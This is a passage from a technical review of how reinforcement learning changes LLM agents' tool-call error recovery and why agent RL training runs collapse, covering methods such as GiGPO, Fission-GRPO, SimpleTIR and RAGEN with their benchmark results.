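Here *r*ᵢ is everything the model wrote in turn *i*, *h*ᵢ is the history, and the two probabilities come from the trained and untrained models. The log ratio reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts, which means they were around 10⁹⁹ times more likely under the trained model than under the untrained one. It was 26 for the untrained model's successful attempts.

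Length explains only part of the gap between the two models' attempts. When Zhu and colleagues paired same-task attempts whose lengths differed by at most 10%, the gap was still 186 on Terminal-Bench and 806 on BFCL. The researchers suggest that RL makes the model more reliable at combining individually plausible actions into long, successful attempts.

The numbers are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it. The single-action measure covers only the action, while the trajectory ratio also includes the reasoning, which can be much longer. A change in how the model phrases its reasoning could account for much of the 228. Text sampled from a model is also, on average, more likely under that model than under any other, and the log ratio tends to grow with every token. Any training that noticeably changed the model would therefore probably produce a large positive value, whether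 or not the change was useful.

The smaller number may be more informative. On average, the untrained model's own text should be less likely under the trained model, which would make the ratio negative. The ratio was positive among the untrained model's successes, which suggests that RL made more likely the successful behavior that the untrained model already showed some of the time. The sampling settings may also have raised the ratio. If these attempts used the same temperature of 0.6 as the other evaluations, they favored the most likely tokens, which RL often makes even more likely.

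### Giving credit to single steps

The flat step scores may come from GRPO's single reward per attempt rather than from RL itself. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). GiGPO keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and adds a second one for each step. It calculates the step advantage by finding states that occur more than once in a group of attempts at the same task and comparing what followed the different actions taken there.

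Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks to the next page and never finds the product. All three clicks start from the same results page, so GiGPO can compare them.

Suppose the purchase comes three turns after the click on the wrong product and one turn after the click on the right one. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the returns are 0.86 for the wrong product, 0.95 for the right one and 0 for "next page". Subtracting the mean of 0.60 gives step advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. GRPO would have given both product clicks the same credit. GiGPO gives more credit to the right one, although it still rewards the mistake because the agent recovered from it.

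On FrozenLake, the model trained with GiGPO made better decisions than the untrained model in both ordinary states and error states. This shows that the matched-state test can detect better ordinary decisions, and that the untrained model had room to improve. Varying the turn budget during GRPO also improved ordinary decisions. The claim that RL improves recovery but not single decisions therefore applies at most to some kinds of RL.

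Luo and colleagues found signs of similar room for improvement in other models. They trained a linear readout to predict the better action from a model's internal activations. The readout was right while the model chose a worse action in 34–58% of states on their grid task and 40–44% on WebShop, so the activations often contained information about the better action that didn't determine the model's choice. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether RL closes this gap, but step-level credit is a plausible way to do it.

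Such credit is often unreliable, because it still depends on what happens later in the attempt. *AdaStep* (2026) gives an example in which GiGPO assigned the same correct action an advantage of +3.33 in a short attempt and −1.51 in a longer one. GiGPO also needs states that recur. On DeepCoder-MT, exact repeats are rare because the state includes a program the model has just written. The model trained with GiGPO was again not consistently better on ordinary states there. Exact repeats are probably rare in many other coding and terminal tasks too. Websites may suit the method better, since agents often return to the same page.

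## Telling error recovery from mere retrying

In the matched-state tests by Zhu and colleagues, the trained model's advantage appeared mainly after errors. But an agent can succeed after an error without skill, because some errors go away by themselves and resending the same call is enough. An agent can also do better after errors because it makes fewer of them per attempt. To separate these cases, researchers have to record what the agent does after each failure and know which response was appropriate.

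### Five responses to a failure

When a call fails in the parcel task, the agent can respond in five ways:

| Response | Example | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the same call | Send `check_address` again, unchanged | The tool timed out |
| Retry with a change | Add the missing postcode | The call was wrong |
| Switch to another route | Find the parcel by order number instead of by item | The tool is down |
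| Check the state | Look up the parcel's current address | The failed call may have taken effect |
| Stop | Tell the customer that it can't be done | The courier has already delivered the parcel |

An agent's retry rate is a poor measure of how well it recovers from errors. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents with unreliable tools, examined what they did right after the first failed call. Retry rates were high for the strongest model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite (which scored 51.3%), and for weaker ones such as GPT-4o (35.9%).

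Extra attempts also helped much less than a hint describing the problem with the tools. These models often couldn't identify the problem themselves but could act on the hint. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the hint, but only 52.0% with ten more rounds and no hint. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 77.5% and 53.5%.

Checking the state matters because an error message doesn't prove that the call had no effect. If `set_address` times out after the server has saved the new address, a second call is pointless. Retrying a bank transfer could send the money twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that checks the external state before it allows a retry, and found that it made agents more reliable.

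The harness may also retry failed tool calls itself. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times. If both checkpoints run in such a harness, the automatic retries make it harder to see whether RL improved simple retrying.

### Three measures

Researchers can measure the response to errors in at least three ways:

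- The *identical-repeat rate* is the share of failed actions that the agent follows with the same action.
- The *correction rate* is the share of failed actions that the agent fixes with its next action.
- *Success after an error* is the share of attempts with at least one error that still reach the goal.

A high rate of identical repeats is usually a bad sign, but after a temporary fault, repeating the call may be the right correction. The rate also depends on what the harness keeps in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate actions, the models assigned the wrong call a probability of 0.06 before trying it and 0.54 after it failed. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the prompt, regardless of the result shown. Replacing the failed call with a description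 of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt from the history made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Larger models may behave differently, but a comparison of a model before and after training needs to use the same rules for what stays in the history in both tests.

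Like the step scores on DeepCoder-MT, the correction rate undervalues actions that gather information, because an agent that checks the state before it fixes the call gets no credit. Counting corrections within two or three actions would be fairer to such agents.

Success after an error includes these slower repairs and is closest to what users care about. But it also depends on everything else the agent does in the attempt, including how many more errors it makes.

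### How much recovery alone can add

As the earlier 30-step example showed, better recovery can raise a score without better first choices. In general, if an agent makes an error on each of *n* steps with probability *e*, recovers from a share *r* of its errors, and fails if any error remains, its chance of success is

*S* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Here are three invented agents on a ten-step task:

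| | Error chance per step | Errors recovered | Success | Success after an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 48% | 21% |
| Better recovery | 10% | 60% | 66% | 49% |
| Fewer errors | 5% | 30% | 70% | 25% |

Doubling the share of errors that the agent recovers from adds 18 points to the score, and halving the chance of an error adds 22. The final scores are too similar to tell from them which of the two happened.

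The last column separates them better, but not perfectly. The agent with fewer errors recovers no better than before, yet its success after an error rises from 21% to 25% because it is less likely to make a second error in the same attempt. Researchers should therefore report the error rate alongside success after an error.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that repairs use no actions. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. They paused attempts partway through and inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history, without changing the state of the game or the number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8.

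Some of this loss came from the longer prompt, since neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. An error can therefore do damage even if the agent repairs it, so avoiding errors probably matters somewhat more than the table suggests.

Wang and colleagues also measured the model's success after an error, both before and after RL that rewarded only the outcome. ReTool here means mathematics problems that the model solves with a code interpreter.

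| Task and model | Attempts with an error | Success after an error | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReTool, Qwen3-4B | 40.3% → 41.4% | 23.7% → 22.7% | 47.9% → 50.4% |
| ReTool, Qwen3-8B | 30.0% → 38.4% | 49.3% → 26.2% | 51.3% → 55.1% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 83.6% → 84.2% | 10.3% → 12.3% | 17.9% → 17.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 27.0% → 18.3% | 8.2% → 21.0% | 31.4% → 31.2% |

After RL, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded half as often following an error in mathematics and more than twice as often in ALFWorld. These changes don't reliably show that its ability to recover changed, because the set of attempts with errors also changed. In mathematics, the trained model may have started to write code for harder problems, where errors are more common and harder to fix. In ALFWorld, overall success stayed the same, which implies that success in error-free attempts fell from about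 40% to 33%. RL may mostly have changed which tasks produced errors.

Another result from Wang and colleagues shows how closely avoiding errors and repairing them are linked in this measure. They added a training signal for the share of an attempt's calls that execute, which favors avoiding errors and gives no specific credit for repairing them. On ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model's success after an error rose to 52.4%, from 21.0% with the outcome reward alone.

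### Inserting failures the agent can't prevent

One way to isolate recovery is to make tools fail at random. Better first choices can't prevent these failures, so a higher score has to come largely from what the agent does afterwards. *Bench2Robust* does this in simulated customer service. Each call has a 60% chance of returning a normal response. It has a 26% chance of not executing and returning an error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and a 14% chance of returning incomplete, outdated or wrong data without warning.

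Random failures alone don't determine what the agent should do, so the framework also assigns each training task to one of three regimes:

1. The original route works, and the agent can get past the random failures by retrying.
2. One tool stays blocked for the whole attempt, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one.
3. No route works, and the agent should stop and hand the case to a human.

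The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO. They also wrote a block of recovery context for the prompt. For each tool and type of error, it lists how often earlier attempts still succeeded. It also names substitute tools and gives rules, such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. The model always had this context during RL, but the researchers tested it both with and without the context. These are the pass rates on 402 held-out retail tasks with the benchmark's standard tools:

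| | Qwen3-4B, no inserted failures | Qwen3-4B, inserted failures | Qwen3-8B, inserted failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| Recovery context | 65.3% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| RL | 64.5% | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| RL and recovery context | 63.9% | 40.8% | 41.4% |

For the smaller model, the context, a few paragraphs of text, added 16.8 points, while RL added 6.3. The two together added 20.7, so RL added only 3.9 points once the context was in the prompt. This comparison somewhat favors the context, because the researchers updated its statistics during the test with the outcomes of earlier test tasks. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, the untrained model scored 23.2% without the context, 37.8% with fixed statistics and 41.6% with updated ones.

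RL barely changed the score without inserted failures, so its 6.3-point gain with them is good evidence that it improved how the agent handles failures. It is weaker evidence of skilled recovery, because an agent can get past every random error message by repeating the call. The framework never inserts more than two random failures in a row on the same tool, so the third call always gets through unless the tool is blocked. Repeating is also safe, because a call that returns an error never takes effect. A harness that automatically repeats failed calls would be a useful baseline, and separate scores for tasks that require a switch would also help.

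The reward limits this strategy, halving if the agent makes the same call three times and falling to zero if it makes the call four times.

The results by type of error suggest that RL taught the agent to do more than retry. With the context in the prompt, RL added 1.0 to 7.3 points on tasks with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, and 10.5 points on tasks where a tool returned wrong facts. Wrong facts come with no error message to prompt a retry, so the agent may have learned to check what it reads. But each model had only one training run, and the breakdown has no error bars.

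The paper also reports that ordinary GRPO left the pass rate with inserted failures almost unchanged, at 23.0% compared with 23.2% before training. This is weak evidence on whether ordinary RL improves recovery, because the same training also did not improve the score without failures (64.9% compared with 65.3%).

The third regime appeared only in training, because the benchmark gives no credit for stopping correctly. The reward gave none either. The share of attempts that the agent handed over rose from 23.7% before it saw impossible tasks to 33.3% in later phases, but an agent that had merely become quicker to give up would show the same rise. A proper test would compare how often the agent stops on impossible tasks and on solvable ones.

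### Turning failed calls into training examples

Ordinary GRPO is poorly suited to teaching recovery because it penalizes a correction in a failed attempt as much as the mistake. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that agents retry more often in attempts that end in failure, so GRPO may penalize many useful retries.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, address this by comparing several responses to the same failure. Their method works like this:

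1. The model makes several attempts at the next tool call in a dialogue, and ordinary GRPO updates it.
2. A program picks out the wrong calls. For a format error, it writes a standard parser message. For a wrong tool or value, a second model writes a realistic error message.
3. The failed call and the message become part of a new prompt, and the model makes several new attempts from there.
4. GRPO scores these attempts against each other.

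Suppose the parcel agent leaves out a required postcode. Ordinary GRPO lowers the probability of that call, but it can reinforce a corrected call only if the model happens to produce one. With this method, the model reads that the postcode is missing and tries again several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that add it. The method uses the model's most recent errors, so the examples change as the model improves.

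Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. They also tried a version that responded to every failure with the same generic instruction to check the format, function name and parameters.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, specific message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 40.9% |
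| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 42.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

With specific messages, Fission-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 3.3 to 4.5 points. With the generic message, its lead was only 0.6 to 1.3 points, which may be noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained the largest model with ordinary GRPO for as many updates as Fission-GRPO, it scored 43.8% in one run and 41.8% in another, compared with 46.1% and 46.8% for Fission-GRPO. Extra training therefore doesn't explain Fission-GRPO's lead.

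The specific messages probably contain some outside help, because the model that writes them sees the correct call. It is told to describe the fault without giving away the answer, and human raters judged that 96 of 100 messages did this. However, in the paper's example of an acceptable message, a parameter "expects value OPEN", which gives the model receiving the message the exact value to write. Real tools sometimes return messages this helpful, but many don't.

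For the 8-billion-parameter model, success after an error rose by 5.7 points, and success without any error rose by 1.75. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from recovery. If the 1.75 points are measured over all tasks, recovery would account for the other 2.25 of the 4 points gained overall, a little more than half. Both increases are relative to ordinary GRPO, which had already raised the untrained model's score by 14 points, so they don't show how much ordinary RL improves recovery.

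In one example from the paper, a file operation went partly wrong and the untrained model kept repeating invalid commands. The model trained with GRPO changed its command, but it invented an argument that the tool didn't have. The model trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file first and then corrected the command. Counting identical repeats would not distinguish the last two models, since both changed their commands.

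### What the warm-up had already changed

Agents can also learn to recover from errors before RL begins. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which a stronger model tries out tools and corrects its own errors. Leaving the corrections out of the examples lowered the fine-tuned model's pass rate from 59.7% to 56.2%. But removing the trial calls or the quality filter lowered it by about as much, so the drop isn't strong evidence that corrections matter more than either of these.

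Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) make a more informative comparison in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*. They prepared Qwen3-4B for RL in several ways, each with 40 training steps. In SFT, the model imitated complete attempts by a teacher, Qwen3-32B. In on-policy warm-up, the smaller model made its own attempts, and the teacher supplied the preferred next token at each point. The smaller model therefore learned what the teacher would do after the smaller model's mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's own attempts. A third version used GRPO without a teacher.

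On ALFWorld's 140 "seen" test tasks, about half of attempts contained an invalid action, both after SFT (50.9%) and after on-policy warm-up (50.0%). However, the model repeated its mistakes immediately much less often after on-policy warm-up. Invalid actions that exactly repeated the previous action made up 0.66% of all its actions, compared with 3.93% after SFT.

The next table combines the "seen" tasks with ALFWorld's 134 "unseen" ones. The first three columns are shares of all actions, and the second includes the third. The last column is the third divided by the sum of the first two, which gives a rough rate of identical repeats.

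| Warm-up | Invalid, first time | Invalid, tried earlier | Invalid, same as the action just before | Invalid actions that repeat the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 3.05% | 10.10% | 5.90% | 45% |
| GRPO | 3.52% | 6.78% | 5.25% | 51% |
| On-policy, with a teacher | 3.14% | 3.19% | 0.53% | 8% |

An invalid action here is one that was not on the game's current list of valid actions. The large difference is between the model that had a teacher for its own mistakes and the other two. After a short RL run of 40 steps, about half of the invalid actions were immediate repeats. Without the same figure for the untrained model, we can't tell whether RL made repetition more or less common.

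Fewer repeats don't always mean that the agent has identified its mistake. In one attempt at putting a clean egg in a microwave, the SFT model put the egg in without washing it, then wrote `end` eleven times, even though it was told each time that nothing had happened. The repetition used up the remaining turns, but the original mistake was not washing the egg. A harness that blocked the second `end` would have saved ten turns without showing the agent what was wrong.

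Qiao and colleagues then tested whether learning from repeated mistakes helps later RL. They reran the on-policy warm-up but removed the teacher's signal wherever the model repeated an invalid action. This affected only 0.35% of the tokens the model wrote. In a control run, they removed the signal from a similar number of randomly chosen actions. They then trained both models with 60 steps of GRPO.

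| Warm-up | Gain in first 20 steps, seen tasks | Gain in first 20 steps, unseen tasks | Final success, seen tasks | Final success, unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full teacher signal | 41.5 points | 32.2 points | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Random actions removed | 42.0 points | 35.2 points | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| Repeated invalid actions removed | 34.6 points | 29.2 points | 95.4% | 92.9% |

Without the signal at repeated mistakes, the early gain on the seen tasks was 7.4 points smaller than in the control run. The two models had almost the same share of valid actions after warm-up, so the difference isn't simply due to one starting RL with more valid commands. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 1.7 points, so the signal seems to have sped up RL more than it raised the final result. The early difference is only suggestive, because each version had one training run and random removal alone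 changed some figures by 2 to 3 points.

The contrast between 3.93% and 0.66% therefore began with the warm-up. Someone who compared only the untrained and final models could easily credit the contrast to RL. RL itself raised success much more than the share of valid actions. After on-policy warm-up, 60 steps of GRPO raised success on the seen tasks from 46.8% to 96.1% and valid actions from 93.9% to 94.8%. After SFT, success rose from 29.6% to 84.0% and valid actions from 87.4% to 92.8%.

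A stable share of valid actions can hide some progress, because successful attempts tend to be shorter and so contain fewer invalid actions in total. Even so, a 0.9-point rise in validity is unlikely to explain most of a 49-point gain in success. The share of all repeated actions fell from 16.4% to 12.9% after on-policy warm-up and from 29.3% to 19.7% after SFT. But these figures include useful repeats, such as returning to the sink to wash a second object, so they don't show how many of the remaining identical mistakes RL removed.

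## Broken tool calls and repetitive loops during training

The comparisons so far mostly involve successful training runs, but many runs fail. An agent's score can climb for a hundred updates and then drop to zero, often because the model stops writing usable tool calls or starts giving nearly the same output for every task. These failures also help explain gains, because a score that falls when the model loses a single ability can also rise when the model gains only that ability. Most of this evidence comes from models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small even by the standards of this field.

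### A score of zero with the skill intact

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on other BFCL tasks fell from 3.5% to 0%, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

To see what had happened, the researchers sorted the outputs from each stage of training into four types:

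1. a well-formed tool call
2. an ordinary reply in plain language
3. a "polluted" output, such as a reply with stray pieces of tool-call markup in it
4. a "collapsed" output, with little more than the marker that opens a tool call and the marker that ends the turn

These markers are control tokens, which the harness uses to find where a call or a turn begins and ends. Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept calls and replies apart. Then fragments of markup began to appear in its replies, and finally almost everything it wrote was of the fourth type. A few control tokens had become so probable that the model produced them instead of content. The record shows the order of events but not why the updates favored these tokens.

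The best evidence that the underlying skill survived comes from a change of syntax. Hao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the tasks of ACEBench in two call formats, the one from training and ACEBench's own. The table shows average scores in percent:

| Training | BFCL, training format | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, its own format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
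| SFT | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| RL interleaved with SFT | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The collapsed GRPO model scored zero on ACEBench in the training format but 24.8% in the other format, almost as much as the untrained model, so it had kept its ability to choose tools and arguments but not improved on it. However, the result shows this only for simpler tasks, because every model, including the untrained one, scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in the other format.

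If damaging a few tokens can cut a score from 31.6% to zero, repairing them can raise it by as much. A model that begins RL with broken control tokens could therefore show a large gain without getting better at choosing tools.

Interleaving RL with SFT was the remedy that worked for both models. During training, the researchers collect the tasks on which every attempt failed and fine-tune the model on the correct solutions, which provides a training signal where the outcome reward gives none. In a second version, another language model comments on the strengths and mistakes of the attempts, and the agent also trains on these comments.

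Running SFT only before RL was less reliable than interleaving the two. It protected Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from 20% after SFT to 0% after RL. With interleaving, Qwen3-1.7B reached 23.3% without the written comments and 19.5% with them. Mixing correct solutions into the groups of attempts, or adding hints to the prompt during the attempts, left both models at 1.5% or lower.

The two interleaved versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than the untrained model on ACEBench, especially when the format differed from the one used in training. In ACEBench's own format, they scored 8.8% and 12.0%, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model. In the training format, they scored 6 to 10 points below the untrained model. Their gains of 16 to 22 points on BFCL therefore seem to depend heavily on BFCL's own tools and on one call syntax.

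### How failed attempts destabilize training

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied a similar collapse in models that solve math problems with Python. The output of the model's code often differs from the text the model was trained on, so the model's next turn becomes more erratic and contains tokens to which the model assigned very low probability. That turn is then added to the prompt, which makes later turns even more erratic. In one of their examples, the model's writing goes from fluent in the first turn to nonsense in the fourth.

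Unlikely tokens can cause very large updates. For a sampled token *c*, the size of the update is proportional to

*ρ* × |*A*| × √(1 − 2*P*(*c*) + Σ *P*(*j*)²)

Here *A* is the attempt's advantage, *P*(*j*) is the probability of each possible token, and *ρ* is the sampled token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The square root is 0.14 if the model wrote the likely token and 1.27 if it wrote the unlikely one, so the update for the unlikely token is nine times as large.

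The ratio *ρ* can increase the update much more. A token probability of 0.5 can at most double, but one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 10. GRPO caps the effect of a high ratio when the advantage is positive, but not when it is negative. A failed attempt with many unlikely tokens can therefore produce a very large update.

Xue and colleagues look for "void turns", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical examples are half-finished code, repetitive text and a turn that ends too early. They leave any attempt that contains a void turn out of the update. Filtering out attempts with unlikely tokens or high importance ratios instead did not stabilize training. With the void-turn filter, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.5% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 22.1% for a model trained without Python.

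This filter never penalizes a void turn directly. It also keeps good early turns from being penalized when the attempt later fails. Without the filter, the penalty on those early turns pushes the model towards answering in a single turn, which is safer but uses the tool less. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore come from preserving multi-turn behavior rather than directly teaching syntax.

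On MATH500, the untrained model solved 51.9% of the problems without Python and only 18.0% with it. After training, it solved 88.4% with Python. About 34 of the 70 points it gained therefore made up for its initially worse performance with the tool, as with the crop-and-zoom tool.

*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also traced a collapse to failed attempts, using a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld. GRPO normally stops lowering a token's probability once the current round of updates has reduced it by a set fraction. Two variants, CISPO and SAPO, have looser limits and can keep lowering it. Models trained with them learned the action format and improved faster at first than with GRPO. Around step 130, the updates exploded, the share of correctly formatted actions fell sharply, and the success rate fell too.

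CISPO finished with a success rate of 54.4% and SAPO with 25.2%, compared with 62.4% for GRPO. When the researchers changed CISPO and SAPO to ignore failed attempts that had already become much less likely, their success rates rose to 78.9% and 76.9%. So the penalties on failures caused most of the harm, although the model had learned to write valid actions by then.

The same study gives a rough estimate of how much penalizing format errors helps when training is stable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added three measures to GRPO one after another. Fine-tuning on the model's own good attempts raised success on ALFWorld by 20.7 points. A penalty for format errors then added 7.3 points, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model added another 18.1. The order may affect these figures, but keeping the model close to its starting point seems to have helped more than penalizing format errors.

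### Valid actions first, then instability

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, followed training on ALFWorld and WebShop with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. In RL on single-turn math problems, entropy usually falls early and stays low. In agents, it often went through a cycle:

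1. Entropy falls while the share of valid actions rises steeply and soon levels off.
2. Entropy shoots up, and valid attempts become less likely.
3. Entropy falls again as the model returns to correct attempts, until the next surge.

Li, Im and Li explain the second phase by how similar the attempts look to the model. Successful and failed attempts at the same task share most of their text, and the model's internal activations for them overlap. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely can therefore also make a successful one less likely. For a small update, the average change in log-likelihood across a group is proportional to

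Σ *A*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

where *A*ⱼ is the advantage of attempt *j* and *c*ⱼ measures how strongly a change to that attempt carries over to the group. Suppose one attempt succeeds and one fails, with advantages of +1 and −1. If *c* is 0.2 for the success and 0.5 for the failure, the sum is −0.3, and the attempts become less likely on average. The probability they lose goes to other text, some of it bad.

During these surges, the models repeated more sentences within a reply and more often selected product attributes that weren't on the page. Once entropy makes the attempts more varied, they interfere with each other less and the correct ones recover. But some faults remain, because an attempt with repeated sentences may still succeed and earn a reward.

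To reduce the interference, the researchers added a training signal that teaches the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. The effect was largest for Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, where GRPO had collapsed to 0% success and the new signal raised the success rate to 79.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, success rose only from 77.0% to 80.1%.

The early plateau in valid actions fits the format-only experiments in mathematics, where format explained most of the improvement at first and little of it later. Gains after the plateau need another explanation, but they could also come from the model regaining valid behavior it had lost during a surge in invalid actions. Evaluating several checkpoints would reveal such a recovery, while comparing only the first and last could miss it.

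### The Echo Trap

A model's outputs can also become less varied while their syntax stays valid. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion parameters on three simple tasks: FrozenLake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Bandit, a one-turn gamble between options with symbolic names. In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of 8 starting situations. Scores often rose at first and then collapsed.

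Early in training on Bandit, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the symbols might mean and which option would pay more. Later, it wrote nearly the same text every time. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. It develops roughly like this:

1. A certain line of reasoning happens to earn a reward.
2. Training makes that wording more likely, including the parts that had nothing to do with the success.
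3. The model's next attempts use the wording more often, and training reinforces it again.
4. The attempts in a group become so similar that they earn nearly the same reward.
5. Comparing them no longer tells the model much about which behavior is better.
6. The updates become erratic, and the score collapses.

Vanishing reward differences lead to larger updates, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 15 of 16 attempts earn 1 and the other earns 0.9 because of a small format penalty, that last attempt's advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had earned 0. This division can't be the whole explanation, because some of the collapses occurred with PPO, an older RL method that uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going.

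A drop in the spread of rewards within groups was often an early warning of collapse. On FrozenLake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the reward kept rising until step 120. On Sokoban, the spread and the reward fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The size of the updates jumped suddenly only later, at step 170 on Bandit and step 110 on Sokoban, and the models rarely recovered afterward.

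The spread also falls when an agent learns to solve every task, since a group of 16 successes has no spread either. On FrozenLake, the agent was performing almost perfectly when the warning appeared. Researchers therefore need to check the average reward and the attempts themselves as well as the spread.

The main remedy is to train only on the starting situations with the most varied rewards. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. Wang, Wang and colleagues also recommend a critic and looser limits on updates that make good attempts more likely. On WebShop, their 3-billion-parameter model did fairly well from the start, and training didn't collapse even without these changes.

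### What *RAGEN-2* changed

The first study treated a fall in entropy as one mark of the trap. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that reasoning can become generic while entropy stays high. For example, a parcel agent might always write that it should find the parcel and verify the details, but word this in ten different ways. The text varies, but none of it depends on what the customer asked for. The paper calls this "template collapse".

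It uses a standard identity from information theory:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)

*H*(*Z*) measures the total variety of the reasoning *Z*. *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures its variety for the same input *X*, and is the entropy researchers usually track. The mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Z*), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while the variety for each input stays high.

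Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate the mutual information by calculating how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest likelihood. If the reasoning is completely generic, that prompt would come out highest only 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64.

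Across their runs, this kind of measure had a rank correlation of up to 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy. It also fell before the task score did, so it can serve as a warning. But the correlation is modest, and a model could score well by copying the customer's request into its reasoning and adding the same boilerplate each time. Because the measure leaves out the action, an agent could also score poorly for generic reasoning and still choose the right action.

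The follow-up also explains the cause differently. RL training usually includes terms that don't depend on the reward, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a bonus for high entropy. When the attempts in a group earn similar rewards, the reward's part of the update shrinks, while the other terms stay the same size. These terms affect every input in much the same way, so they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks.

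Two experiments support this account. The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards and found that the part of the update that came from the reward grew with the variance, while the rest stayed flat. They also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The higher the variance of the rewards, the better the model performed and the more its reasoning depended on the input.

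The remedy is again to filter out prompts whose rewards vary little, but the number kept now depends on the batch. The software ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance. With PPO, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's best score from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, it raised the score by 9 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on FrozenLake. The filter stopped helping when 80% or more of the movement on FrozenLake was random, presumably because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

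Filtering can also remove attempts that would teach the model correct formatting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues discarded all groups in which every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. With GRPO, this lowered success on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 49.6% and on WebShop from 57.7% to 46.2%. They note that in many early groups every attempt fails because of format errors, and that the model can still learn from the format penalty in these groups. A filter based on reward variance would keep such a group if only some of its attempts had incurred the penalty.

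Together, these studies show that entropy is a poor guide to whether a training run is going well. It can fall in an Echo Trap, stay high in template collapse, and rise sharply when valid attempts become less likely.

### Measuring loops within an attempt

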